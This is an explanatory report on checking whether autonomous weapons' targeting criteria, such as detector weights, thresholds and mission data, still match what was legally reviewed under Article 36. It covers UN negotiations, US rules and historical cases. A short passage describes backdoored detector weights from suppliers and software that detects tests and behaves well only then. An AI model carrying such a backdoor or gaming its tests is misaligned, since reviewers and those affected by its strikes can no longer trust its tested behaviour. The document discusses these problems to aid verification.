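# Verifying that a fielded autonomous weapon's targeting criteria match what was legally reviewed

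## What has to match what?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some have been in service for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, became operational in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Until recently, such weapons mostly fired at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Machine learning now lets engineers build weapons that search for other kinds of targets in busier surroundings.

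Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires states that have joined the treaty to assess whether the use of a new weapon would break international law. This assessment is called the legal review. The reviewers rely on a certified specification, which is the written description of permitted targets, conditions of use and required performance. They also rely on tests of the reviewed build, which is one exact combination of software, model weights and settings.

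A shell in a depot stays the kind of shell that the testers fired, but an autonomous weapon's targeting criteria can change after review. These criteria, meaning everything that helps determine what the weapon treats as a target, are largely files that a technician with a cable can replace without altering the casing. Nobody can tell from the outside whether the weapon still applies the criteria that the reviewers approved.

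### From many candidates to one target

Sari describes target selection under NATO doctrine as a series of filtering steps. The alliance's governing council first approves the sets of targets that staff may consider. Intelligence staff then find candidates and build a file on each, and other staff check how accurate and recent the intelligence is. Next, the military validates each candidate by asking whether it is a lawful objective and whether attacking it would fit the rules of engagement. A commander ranks the remaining candidates and orders attacks on some of them. Just before firing, the crew must obtain positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object in front of them is a valid military objective.

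An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this process. Humans choose a category of target, such as a type of enemy vehicle, describe how the weapon should recognise it, and set how close a match must be. The weapon then searches an area, compares its sensor data with the stored description, and is permitted to attack anything that matches well enough. In the ordinary process a lawyer may have looked at the file on a particular bridge or headquarters, but nobody has looked at the particular vehicle that an autonomous weapon attacks. People made the legal judgement earlier, about the whole category, and it is applied to that vehicle only through the targeting criteria, so an error or a change in the criteria directly affects what the weapon destroys.

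Diplomats have drawn the boundary of the category in much the same place. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a characterization of these weapons on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in the UN transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair had explained the wording at the group's last session, also transcribed by the UN. It classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon is autonomous if personnel give it a class of targets and it determines which objects belong to that class. If personnel pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the target themselves.

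Sari would drop "identify" from the list of what such a weapon does and keep only "select and engage", arguing that people do part of the identifying when they write the target profile. The objection is about drafting, but it also matters for verification because some of what has to be checked is human work that was finished before launch.

### Rules and learned models

The written description of a target can take two very different forms. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, carries a library of signals from hostile air-defence radars. It flies to an area set before launch and circles while it searches for radar emissions. It compares any signal it detects with the library and dives onto the source if they match. If the radar goes silent before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

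A specialist can print such a library and read it entry by entry. If someone has added the signal of a civilian air-traffic radar, comparing the old list with the new one will show the extra line. The criterion is also close to the legal category. Sari notes that the Harpy confirms its target by the hostile emission, which is the same feature that defines the class.

The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, works from learned patterns. According to the manufacturer, deep learning extracts the characteristics of a target type ahead of the strike, and the bomb matches its camera picture against them. Sari calls these patterns "proxy features", because they stand in for the facts that matter in law. How faithfully the weapon applies the approved category then depends on how well the patterns track those facts. (In normal use the pilot assigns each SPICE-250 a target, so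 Sari has to imagine a freer version of it to make the argument.)

The learned part of such a weapon is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns the pixels of an image into a score, here between 0 and 1. The multipliers are called weights, and there are often millions of them. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little over many labelled pictures, until pictures labelled "tank" produce high scores and other pictures produce low ones. The threshold is the score at which the software starts treating an object as a target. A score of 0.90 means that nine in ten such objects are tanks only if engineers have compared scores with actual counts and adjusted the scores to agree, and then only for scenes like the ones they counted in.

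Nobody can read a model's weights and find the part that describes a tank. Comparing two sets of weights as files is easy and shows whether they differ, but it doesn't show whether the difference would make the weapon treat a tractor as a target.

### A munition that hunts tanks

An invented weapon makes the rest easier to follow. It is a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It has a camera and a neural network that scores each object in view. The legal reviewers approved it to attack tanks, inside a set area, and only when the detector gives a score of at least 0.90. In symbols, the munition may attack an object *x* only if

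*s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, and *x* lies inside *A*, and *t* ≤ *T*

where *s* is the score that the network computes with its weights, *τ* is the threshold of 0.90, *A* is the permitted area, *t* is the time since launch and *T* is the time limit. The targeting criteria are this whole condition. The weights are part of the build. The values of *τ*, *A* and *T* are in the mission data, a file that the crew loads before each sortie.

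Diplomats are already discussing limits of this kind. The chair's earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It also calls on them to ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.

The tank-hunter is a deliberately easy case because a tank is a military objective by nature. A civilian bus becomes one only while it carries troops and is protected again once they get off. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses the bus example to argue for restricting autonomous weapons to objectives by nature, a restriction that had by then been dropped from the group's draft report. A tank's shape largely establishes its status, but no camera could determine the status of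 a bus that way. Any difficulty in checking the tank-hunter's criteria would therefore be worse for a weapon permitted to attack a wider range of targets.

### Three matches

The statement that the munition in the field "still matches the review" combines three claims that require different evidence.

The simplest claim is that the fielded build, meaning the software, weights and settings now in the deployed weapon, is identical to the reviewed build. Engineers can test this by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the files.

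Another claim is that the build, run at the reviewed settings, behaves as the certified specification describes. It attacks tanks and leaves other things alone, within the error rate the specification allows and in the conditions it names. This claim is statistical, so neither one wrong strike nor a hundred correct ones would settle whether it is true.

The claim about limits is that the mission data and the operator's settings stay within what the reviewers approved. Here that means a threshold no lower than 0.90, an area no wider than the permitted one and a flight no longer than *T*. This has to hold for every sortie, because the crew reloads the mission data file before each one.

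Suppose the manufacturer retrains the detector on pictures of snow-covered ground and sends the new weights to every unit. Nearly every weight is different, so the fielded build is no longer the reviewed build, although the crews still load the approved area and a threshold of 0.90. The new network may be better at telling tanks from other vehicles, but the test results in the review came from the old weights. Until somebody tests the new ones, nobody knows whether the weapon still meets its specification.

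A munition's behaviour can fail to match its specification even if the build has not changed since the review. In this example, every file is identical to the one the reviewers had, and the mission data are in order, but the test pictures included hardly any tracked excavators with the arm folded forward. Over a quarry, the detector scores one excavator after another at about 0.94, although the specification permits only tanks. This mismatch already existed when the munition was approved, so comparing files would not have revealed it.

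In a last case, the fielded build is the reviewed one and performs exactly as specified at a threshold of 0.90, but the unit using it changes what it can attack without altering the code or weights. Because its munitions keep coming back without finding a target, the unit lowers the threshold to 0.70. This makes targets of self-propelled guns and some heavy lorries, which score between 0.70 and 0.90. The unit could instead have left the threshold alone and drawn the permitted area over a village.

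The identity check is needed because nobody can test the weapon's behaviour on every vehicle in every light from every angle. If such testing were possible, the check would be unnecessary, since what ultimately matters is what the weapon attacks. When the fielded build is identical to the reviewed one, the old test results still apply, but with all their gaps, as in the case of the excavators.

A strike can be unlawful even when all three matches hold. A tank parked against the wall of a full hospital may score the same as a tank in an empty field. Sari argues that the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain, can be applied only once the actual target is known. With a weapon like this one, the target is known only after launch. The matches establish that the weapon applies the approved criteria, but whoever orders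 the attack is still responsible for the other conditions that make a strike lawful.

### Who is checking, and for what

"Verification" causes confusion here because engineers and arms controllers use it differently. Engineers use it to mean establishing that software meets its specification. Arms controllers use it to mean gathering and analysing information to judge whether a state is keeping its obligations. Mittelsteadt (2021) notes the difference in *AI Verification* and uses only the arms controllers' sense. Lawyers also speak of "target verification", the duty of those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective.

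One of the two main senses of "match" can hold without the other. Engineers may verify the reviewed build flawlessly while the state loads a different one into its munitions. In the excavator case, the state may have followed every procedure it promised and still own a weapon that fails its specification. Of the three matches, the one about behaviour is an engineering question, while the other two depend more on custody, record-keeping and the honesty of the people who hold the weapon.

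Mittelsteadt addresses an easier problem than the tank-hunter poses. He asks whether a system contains AI and which functions the AI could control, so that an inspector could confirm, for example, that a human still decides whether to fire. Everyone already knows that the tank-hunter's software makes that decision, so the dispute would be over what it fires at.

He also borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who held that verification is good enough if it reveals any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. That standard suits missile counts better than targeting criteria. If the threshold on forty munitions dropped from 0.90 to 0.70, those munitions could kill lorry drivers even if the change gave no advantage that a rival would need to answer.

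The difficulty of verification depends on who is doing it. The state that owns the weapon has the best access, since it can open any munition and, if its contracts allow, read the source code and rerun the tests. Its problems are mostly those of a large organisation. Contractors, depots and units each hold slightly different versions, and a crew occasionally changes a setting without reporting it.

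An ally or buyer typically gets a working weapon and the documents the contract provides for. Even a friendly seller may keep the source code and training images as trade secrets while continuing to send updates. A buyer that is party to Additional Protocol I must conduct its own legal review, but may have to rely largely on the seller's word.

When a rival state sends an inspector, the host state, whose weapon is being inspected, can choose which munition to present and may control the equipment that reads it out, so the inspector has to allow for staging. The host also has reason to distrust the inspector, because someone who learns exactly how the detector scores a tank can work out which paint or netting would bring the score below 0.90. Mittelsteadt lists secrecy, the complexity of the software and AI's lack of visible markers among the main obstacles to inspection.

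There is not yet a treaty on autonomous weapons for such an inspector to enforce. In November 2026 the states party to the Convention gave the expert group two more years to elaborate an instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that they put off deciding whether it will be binding. Access to software was already contentious. According to the UN transcript of the group's closing session in September, Türkiye accepted the report but stated for the record that it should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

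## What does a legal review of a weapon approve, and when must it be repeated?

Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers must consider every rule of international law that applies to their state, including human rights and environmental law as well as the law of armed conflict. The duty also applies in peacetime, and it begins when a state starts studying a weapon. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), a light review is enough at that stage, and a closer one should follow once development begins. The United Kingdom reviews the weapons it buys even if another state already has them in service and may have reviewed them.

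The scope of an autonomous weapon's legal review depends on which of its parts count as the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland told the UN expert group in 2017 that a review of a missile must cover its built-in targeting sensor. Buchan applies the same test to software, counting it as part of the weapon system if an attack depends on it. The tank-hunter's network and threshold would clearly fall within the review.

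A headquarters program that compiles target libraries is harder to classify. Under Article 36 it would probably count as a "means of warfare", a term for equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. The United States, however, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the program would get a legal review there only if it were classified as one of these. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, its reviewers would have to trace the targeting criteria back to wherever staff write them.

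### What reviewers see and what they decide

Each state chooses its own review procedure. Several keep a standing committee, but a state can also convene one when needed or assign the review to a single defence ministry official. Buchan thinks even a commander in the field could carry out a review with a legal adviser's help, but he doubts the two would know enough to judge a weapon that uses AI.

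Reviewers are mainly lawyers, so they depend on engineers for test results, computer models, technical specifications and an account of how the developers trained the system. Neural networks make the review harder. Buchan warns that if tests show a network separates soldiers from civilians well but nobody can explain why, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". The training data may also leave out the kind of place where the weapon will be used. If the system keeps learning in service, the test results describe an earlier version of it.

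Buchan says engineers must satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. Otherwise, the reviewers may have to restrict it to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or require direct human control. If no restriction is enough, they can refuse approval.

Conditional approval is likely to be common for autonomous weapons. Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and chooses its own targets. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. Australia's standard formula for such cases is to find the weapon "generally lawful" and attach "employment considerations".

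The ICRC's guide to weapon reviews, which Buchan quotes, advises writing such conditions into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. Part of what the reviewers approved is therefore recorded outside the weapon. Suppose the tank-hunter's reviewers had forbidden crews to launch it in falling snow. An inspector could read every file in the munition without finding that rule, and would need launch records and weather reports to learn whether crews obey it.

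Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not possible misuse. The unit that lowered its threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 was using its munitions outside the approval, so its conduct alone doesn't show that the review was bad. But if headquarters knew that most units did the same, using 0.70 would have become the expected use, and nobody would have reviewed it.

### Few known reviews, and little to compare against

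More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I. Buchan cites a 2019 count that found fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. The true number may be higher, because states usually conduct reviews in secret and classify the results, but he concludes that many parties probably do not meet their obligation.

Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol but conduct reviews anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Some lawyers derive a duty to review from the first article of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. Buchan accepts the argument but thinks it would require states to review a weapon only before fielding it, and only against the law of armed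 conflict.

No outside body checks a review or confirms that one took place. France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures, and some have started to. Australia, for example, publishes its guide. A guide explains how a state's lawyers conduct a review, but an inspector would need to know what they concluded about a particular weapon.

An inspector from a rival state who wants to compare the tank-hunter with its approval therefore does not have the certified specification at the start. The host state could write a new one for the visit. If it listed "tanks, self-propelled guns and heavy lorries", a threshold of 0.70 would appear to comply. The inspector would need evidence that the same text existed on the day of approval. The host could provide this by handing over a hash of the document that day and the document itself later, but both sides would have to agree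 to this before the weapon entered service. Without such evidence, the inspector could show only that the weapon matches the host's current description of it.

The wording of Article 36 does not require a written record, and a state that lets one official decide may have little on file beyond a signature. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle for the state's own auditors, since they can ask for the classified file, but they too can check a weapon only against conditions that were written down precisely. They could not determine whether 0.85 is an acceptable threshold from the phrase "suitable for use against armour in open terrain".

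### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and lawyers disagree about when a change makes an existing weapon new. Buchan argues that a state must review a weapon again only after a material change, and that it has to judge case by case whether a change is material. In one of his examples, programmers modify software that passively defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks, and the state needs a fresh review. He says a state doesn't need one if engineers make an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, because the drone functions as before.

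Australia takes a wider view in its 2024 guide, which extends the review of an autonomous weapon over its whole life, from the first idea through purchase to service. The lawyers Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders took a similar position in 2023. Buchan disagrees and holds that Article 36 does not require continuous review. The United Kingdom's published policy is that any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review.

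The best argument for the other side comes from Buchan's own account of AI, which warns that a system that learns in service may start to behave in ways its testers never saw. Under his rule, the state would owe a new review once that change became material, but it can't tell when that happens without monitoring the weapon throughout its life. The two positions are therefore closer in practice than in theory. The remaining dispute is whether that monitoring is part of the legal duty and whether lawyers must take part in it.

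The snow-trained detector from the earlier example shows how hard it can be to judge whether a change is material. The munition's written task has not changed, so the state has to test the new weights to find out, and those tests would supply much of the evidence for a new review. Comparing hashes would not help, because the hash also changes when a programmer corrects a spelling mistake in a menu.

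A workable routine would be to test every changed build and send it for legal review if the results moved by more than an agreed amount. Medical device regulators go further and let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance.

Buchan argues that a state must also repeat a review when its legal obligations change. If a future treaty restricted autonomous weapons to certain targets, a state that joined it would have to review its munitions again, even if their files had not changed.

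### Tyres on tanks

US rules on modifications are more detailed than Article 36. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers who work in military law, summarise them in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Defense Department Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, applies the same requirement to autonomous weapons that the department buys or modifies.

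Army Regulation 27-53 requires the National Security Law Division, a central office of military lawyers, to review a weapon before soldiers receive it. If soldiers then modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion lapses and the division must review the weapon again.

Reviewers ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering by design, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They may approve a weapon with restrictions on its use, or with recommendations about training and rules of engagement.

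McKee and Colclough test these rules on a scenario from a symposium held in May 2025. An enemy covers its tanks with tyres, and the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. Engineers can update the software, but the enemy will soon try something else, so the next update may have to reach the front within hours. The scenario does not specify which of these updates needs a new legal review.

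Suppose engineers collect several hundred pictures of tyre-covered tanks, retrain the tank-hunter's detector overnight and send out new weights. Under Directive 2311.01 the munition is now a modified weapon and needs a review. Regulation 27-53 is less clear. The intended use is still to attack tanks, and the anticipated effect is still a destroyed tank, so a unit's lawyer could conclude in good faith that the old opinion stands.

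But the new detector may have learned to treat tyres as a sign of a tank. Farmers often use old tyres to hold down the plastic sheets over silage heaps, and such a heap might now score 0.92. The old tests cannot rule this out, because they measured a detector with different weights.

The unit can also solve the problem more quickly, without engineers, by lowering the threshold until tyre-covered tanks count as targets again, but the lorries then count as targets too. A lawyer who looks only for modified software would miss the lower threshold, because the crew sets it in the mission data.

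McKee and Colclough think that the Army's central office would be too slow in such a war, and call it a "single point of failure". They suggest letting legal advisers in the units do preliminary reviews, with final approval coming from higher up as the weapon matures. The Army could delegate more of this authority during combat. Alternatively, headquarters could review the basic system once and leave later modifications to lawyers at theatre level, who cover a whole region of operations. The Army would then need a stricter definition of a substantial modification, and in particular would have to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new review. They also propose a streamlined board at the central office to fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort them.

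These proposals would shorten the wait for a lawyer more than the wait for evidence. A brigade's legal adviser has no test range and probably no detector specialist, and without new test results would be approving the update largely on trust. The fast-track board has a better chance of shortening both waits, because a central office can keep engineers and a standard set of test pictures at hand.

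Delegation would also complicate later checks. If two theatres each approved ten updates to the tank-hunter, there could be twenty reviewed builds. An auditor who found one in a munition would have to find out which theatre had approved it and for which conditions, and whether the munition had since moved to the other theatre.

The Pentagon has had an opportunity to settle when retraining calls for a new review. It issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised it in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews, as CSIS reports. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*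 urged the department to use the update to tighten its definitions. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the question of retraining remains open.

### Modifications and learning in the UN drafts

The December 2025 rolling text of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) recommends that states review any modification with "a significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This wording covers the tyre update more clearly than the Army's regulation does, because the update's purpose is to change what the weapon identifies. However, the recommended review is narrower for a modified weapon than for a new one, since the text mentions only the law of armed conflict rather than international law in general.

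The clause against weapons significantly changing their own mission parameters covers changes made "through real-time machine learning", but the text does not define the term "mission parameters". In the tank-hunter, these would naturally be the threshold, the permitted area and the time limit. If the network adjusted its own weights in flight, all three would keep their approved values while the scores changed. An object that scored 0.80 at launch might score 0.93 an hour later. The reference to machine learning suggests that the drafters wanted to prevent this, but a state could argue that the weights are not mission parameters.

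Early in 2026, participants in the talks raised concerns about the word "significantly", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. A few also pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and some objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reminded delegates that parties to Additional Protocol I already have a legal duty to conduct these reviews.

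The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists three later versions: a new rolling text dated 5 June, a draft report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September, the day before the group adopted the final report. The chair said the September draft now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Buchan also uses "material", and the same difficulty remains. The word supplies no test or number, so two engineers looking at the snow-trained detector could still disagree about whether its change was material.

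The verb for legal reviews also became stronger. It was "should" in the December text and, judging by the statement Türkiye read into the record, "must" by the closing session. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, accepted "must" on the understanding that it reflects existing obligations and that each state conducts reviews according to its own. According to the UN transcript, it added that accepting the word did not mean recognising a rule of customary law. On that reading, "must" creates no new duty for a state outside the Protocol.

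The drafts also contain duties that would produce useful evidence. According to the ICRC, the July version has clauses on testing weapons in realistic and variable surroundings, and on making their operation predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In September the chair softened a related passage so that it called only for ensuring that the matter can be understood, because, he said, actual understanding is difficult to ensure.

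The December text does not provide for verification through inspections or declarations to other states, and it creates no body to receive such declarations. It encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. It also says that each state "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict, but these mechanisms are not accountable to anyone outside the state. In the UN transcript of the September preparatory meeting, the chair's outline of the final report lists the characterization of the weapons, the applicable law, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but not inspection.

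### The November 2026 Review Conference

The final report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control these weapons.

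Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the Convention works by consensus, and Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law governs the technology.

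On 21 November the conference instead agreed on the two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, which leaves the legal form open until states have drafted the text. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. States could still add a verification clause during those two years, but under the consensus rule any one of the 128 parties could block it.

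## How do a weapon's targeting criteria come to differ from what was reviewed?

Most changes to a weapon's targeting criteria come from routine work, such as when engineers retrain a detector, a factory fits a cheaper camera, or a crew adjusts a setting. Somebody may also tamper with the files. Sometimes the weapon stays the same while its surroundings change. The table lists eight such events and their effect on the three matches, using the tank-hunter as an example.

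| Event | Is it still the reviewed build? | Does it behave as specified? | Are the settings within approved limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the model | No | Unknown until tested | Yes, on paper |
| Engineers compress the model for a smaller chip | No | Unknown until tested | Yes, on paper |
| The factory fits a new camera | Yes, if only the files count | Unknown until tested | Yes |
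| Staff load new mission data | Yes | Yes, at the reviewed settings | Depends on the file |
| The crew lowers the threshold | Yes | Yes, at the reviewed threshold | No |
| The crew selects another operating mode | Yes | Yes, in the reviewed mode | Not if the reviewers never approved the mode |
| Somebody alters files without permission | No, unless it happened before the review | Perhaps only during tests | Depends on which file |
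| The surroundings change | Yes | Unknown outside the tested conditions | Yes, unless the approval excludes the new conditions |

### Changes to the model and the camera

Retraining produces a new build, as in the snow example, and can also invalidate the approved threshold. The reviewers accepted 0.90 because tests of the old network showed how often civilian vehicles reached that score, and the new network may score them differently.

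Compression has similar effects and is easier to overlook. Developers typically train a network on a large computer that stores each weight as a 32-bit number. A small drone's chip may not have enough memory for this, so engineers round every weight to one of 256 values, which need only 8 bits each. The tiny rounding errors carry through the network's layers and slightly change the final scores. A lorry that scored 0.89 before compression might score 0.91 afterwards and become a target. Average accuracy may hardly change, because most objects score far from the threshold.

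Makers of cheap drones have good reason to compress their models. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that contains a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100. The company says it has made target-recognition networks run efficiently on very inexpensive hardware. If reviewers test a full-size model and the factory installs a compressed one, the weapon already differs from the reviewed build when it is delivered.

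A new camera can change the scores even if every file stays the same, because the pixel values depend on the camera's lens, resolution and angle. An identity check that covers only files would miss this change, so the record of a reviewed build should also name the camera and its mounting.

CSIS reports that in 2022 a Ukrainian team that analyses imagery for the defence ministry trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from fixed roadside cameras. These models became less useful after Russian forces left northern Ukraine, because the team then had to work with drone footage, which showed objects at different angles, sizes and resolutions. Small models, each built for a particular kind of footage, have proved much more accurate than one large model, so the team and its partners now build many of them, which gives an auditor more builds to track.

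Another company, ZIR System, sells a kit with a computer, a camera and a trained detector that fits many types of drone. For fixed-wing drones, it lets the manufacturer decide where to put the camera, so two aircraft could have the same detector weights but different views of the ground. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that guidance modules in Ukraine are tuned to particular airframes and that units cannot swap them in the field.

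### Changes to mission data and settings

ZIR's detector recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans and lorries as well as tanks and artillery. In an autonomous weapon built on such a detector, a short list of permitted classes might be the only thing preventing it from targeting minivans as well as tanks. One wrong entry in that list would put the weapon outside its approval, even with the software build unchanged and the detector labelling every vehicle correctly.

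Mission data can also be within every approved limit and still be out of date. Staff might draw the tank-hunter's permitted area around an army depot that has since become a market. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 123 children (Erfan, 2026). Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software that the Pentagon used, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). Better criteria for recognising military targets would not have corrected the old information about the site.

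An operator who switches a weapon's mode can change its targeting more than a change to any number in the mission data would. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* relays a New Scientist report that Ukraine tested quadcopters with an AI mode called "Terminator". After launch towards the front line, the drones switched into this mode, then searched for and attacked targets without human supervision. If a drone has both a piloted mode and an autonomous mode like this, its files are the same in both. A review that covered only the piloted mode would not have approved what the drone does in the autonomous one.

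### What a lower threshold costs

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over a month the tank-hunters see 10,000 civilian vehicles. The false-alarm rate is the share of those vehicles that the software treats as targets. In tests it was 0.01% at a threshold of 0.90 and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. The expected number of false targets is the number of vehicles multiplied by the rate:

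- at 0.90: 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1
- at 0.80: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

The crew has a reason to lower the threshold, since the change would look like an improvement if they counted only destroyed tanks. Suppose there are also 20 enemy tanks in the area, and the detector finds 16 of them at a threshold of 0.90 and 18 at 0.80. The lower threshold also adds nine civilian vehicles to the list of targets, which raises their share from 1 in 17 (about 6%) to 10 in 28 (about 36%).

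This tenfold increase comes from the test results and can't be calculated from the two thresholds alone. With another detector, the same change might double the number of false targets or multiply it by fifty. An auditor who finds 0.80 in a mission file knows the crew has broken the limit, but needs the test results to judge how much harm that could do.

The munitions could produce just as many false targets at the approved threshold. If they flew over busier roads and scanned 100,000 civilian vehicles, a rate of 0.01% would also yield ten false targets. The build and settings would be the approved ones, and the detector would perform as specified. All three matches would hold unless the approval limited the amount of civilian traffic.

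These figures are averages, and real errors tend to cluster. One model of excavator in one quarry could account for all ten false targets, while thousands of ordinary cars produce none.

### Unauthorised alteration

Someone with access to a depot's loading equipment could replace the weights or add an entry to a target library. Comparing the files with the reviewed ones should reveal the change, unless that person can also falsify the comparison. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, requires a PIN before each mission. This prevents an enemy who captures the drone without the code from using its targeting function, but it does not establish that the files are the approved ones.

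Tampering before the review is harder to find. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, point out that AI systems depend on models and datasets from outside suppliers, and that a supplier's weights can bring a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular input) into a fielded system. For example, a detector might score tanks normally in every test but give a low score to any tank with a certain painted mark. If the reviewers tested that detector, the reviewed and fielded builds would contain the same backdoor, so comparing their hashes would not reveal it.

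A manufacturer could also write software that detects a test and behaves well only then, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

### The same software in different surroundings

The excavators exposed a gap in the test pictures, and moving the weapon to new surroundings can expose many more. Drones with machine learning still needed people to modify and train their models for new environments, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025). Ukraine's defence ministry now gives companies combat data recorded in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. If reviewers approved the tank-hunter for open country in summer and a unit uses it in a snow-covered town, the unit has broken the conditions of approval. If the approval doesn't mention snow or towns, the unit has broken no rule, but nobody knows whether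 the weapon meets its specification there.

In one well-documented case, the targeting criteria of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, did not suit their surroundings. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry.

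The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). One class was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad because they drew on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's IFF did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's screen therefore showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

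The Board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It did not report that anybody had altered the software. Comparing the fielded files with the reviewed ones would presumably have revealed no problem, even though the criteria were unsuitable for a place where friendly aircraft regularly descended to land.

Whether the Patriot behaved as specified depends on which targets a specification would have permitted. Attacking the Tornado was an error if the specification permitted attacks only on anti-radiation missiles, but if it permitted attacks on anything with a certain flight profile, the computer classified the Tornado correctly and the specification was at fault.

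The battery's data was also incomplete. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted IFF code, Mode 1, alongside the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the Board believed the poor links to headquarters might have made the codes harder to obtain.

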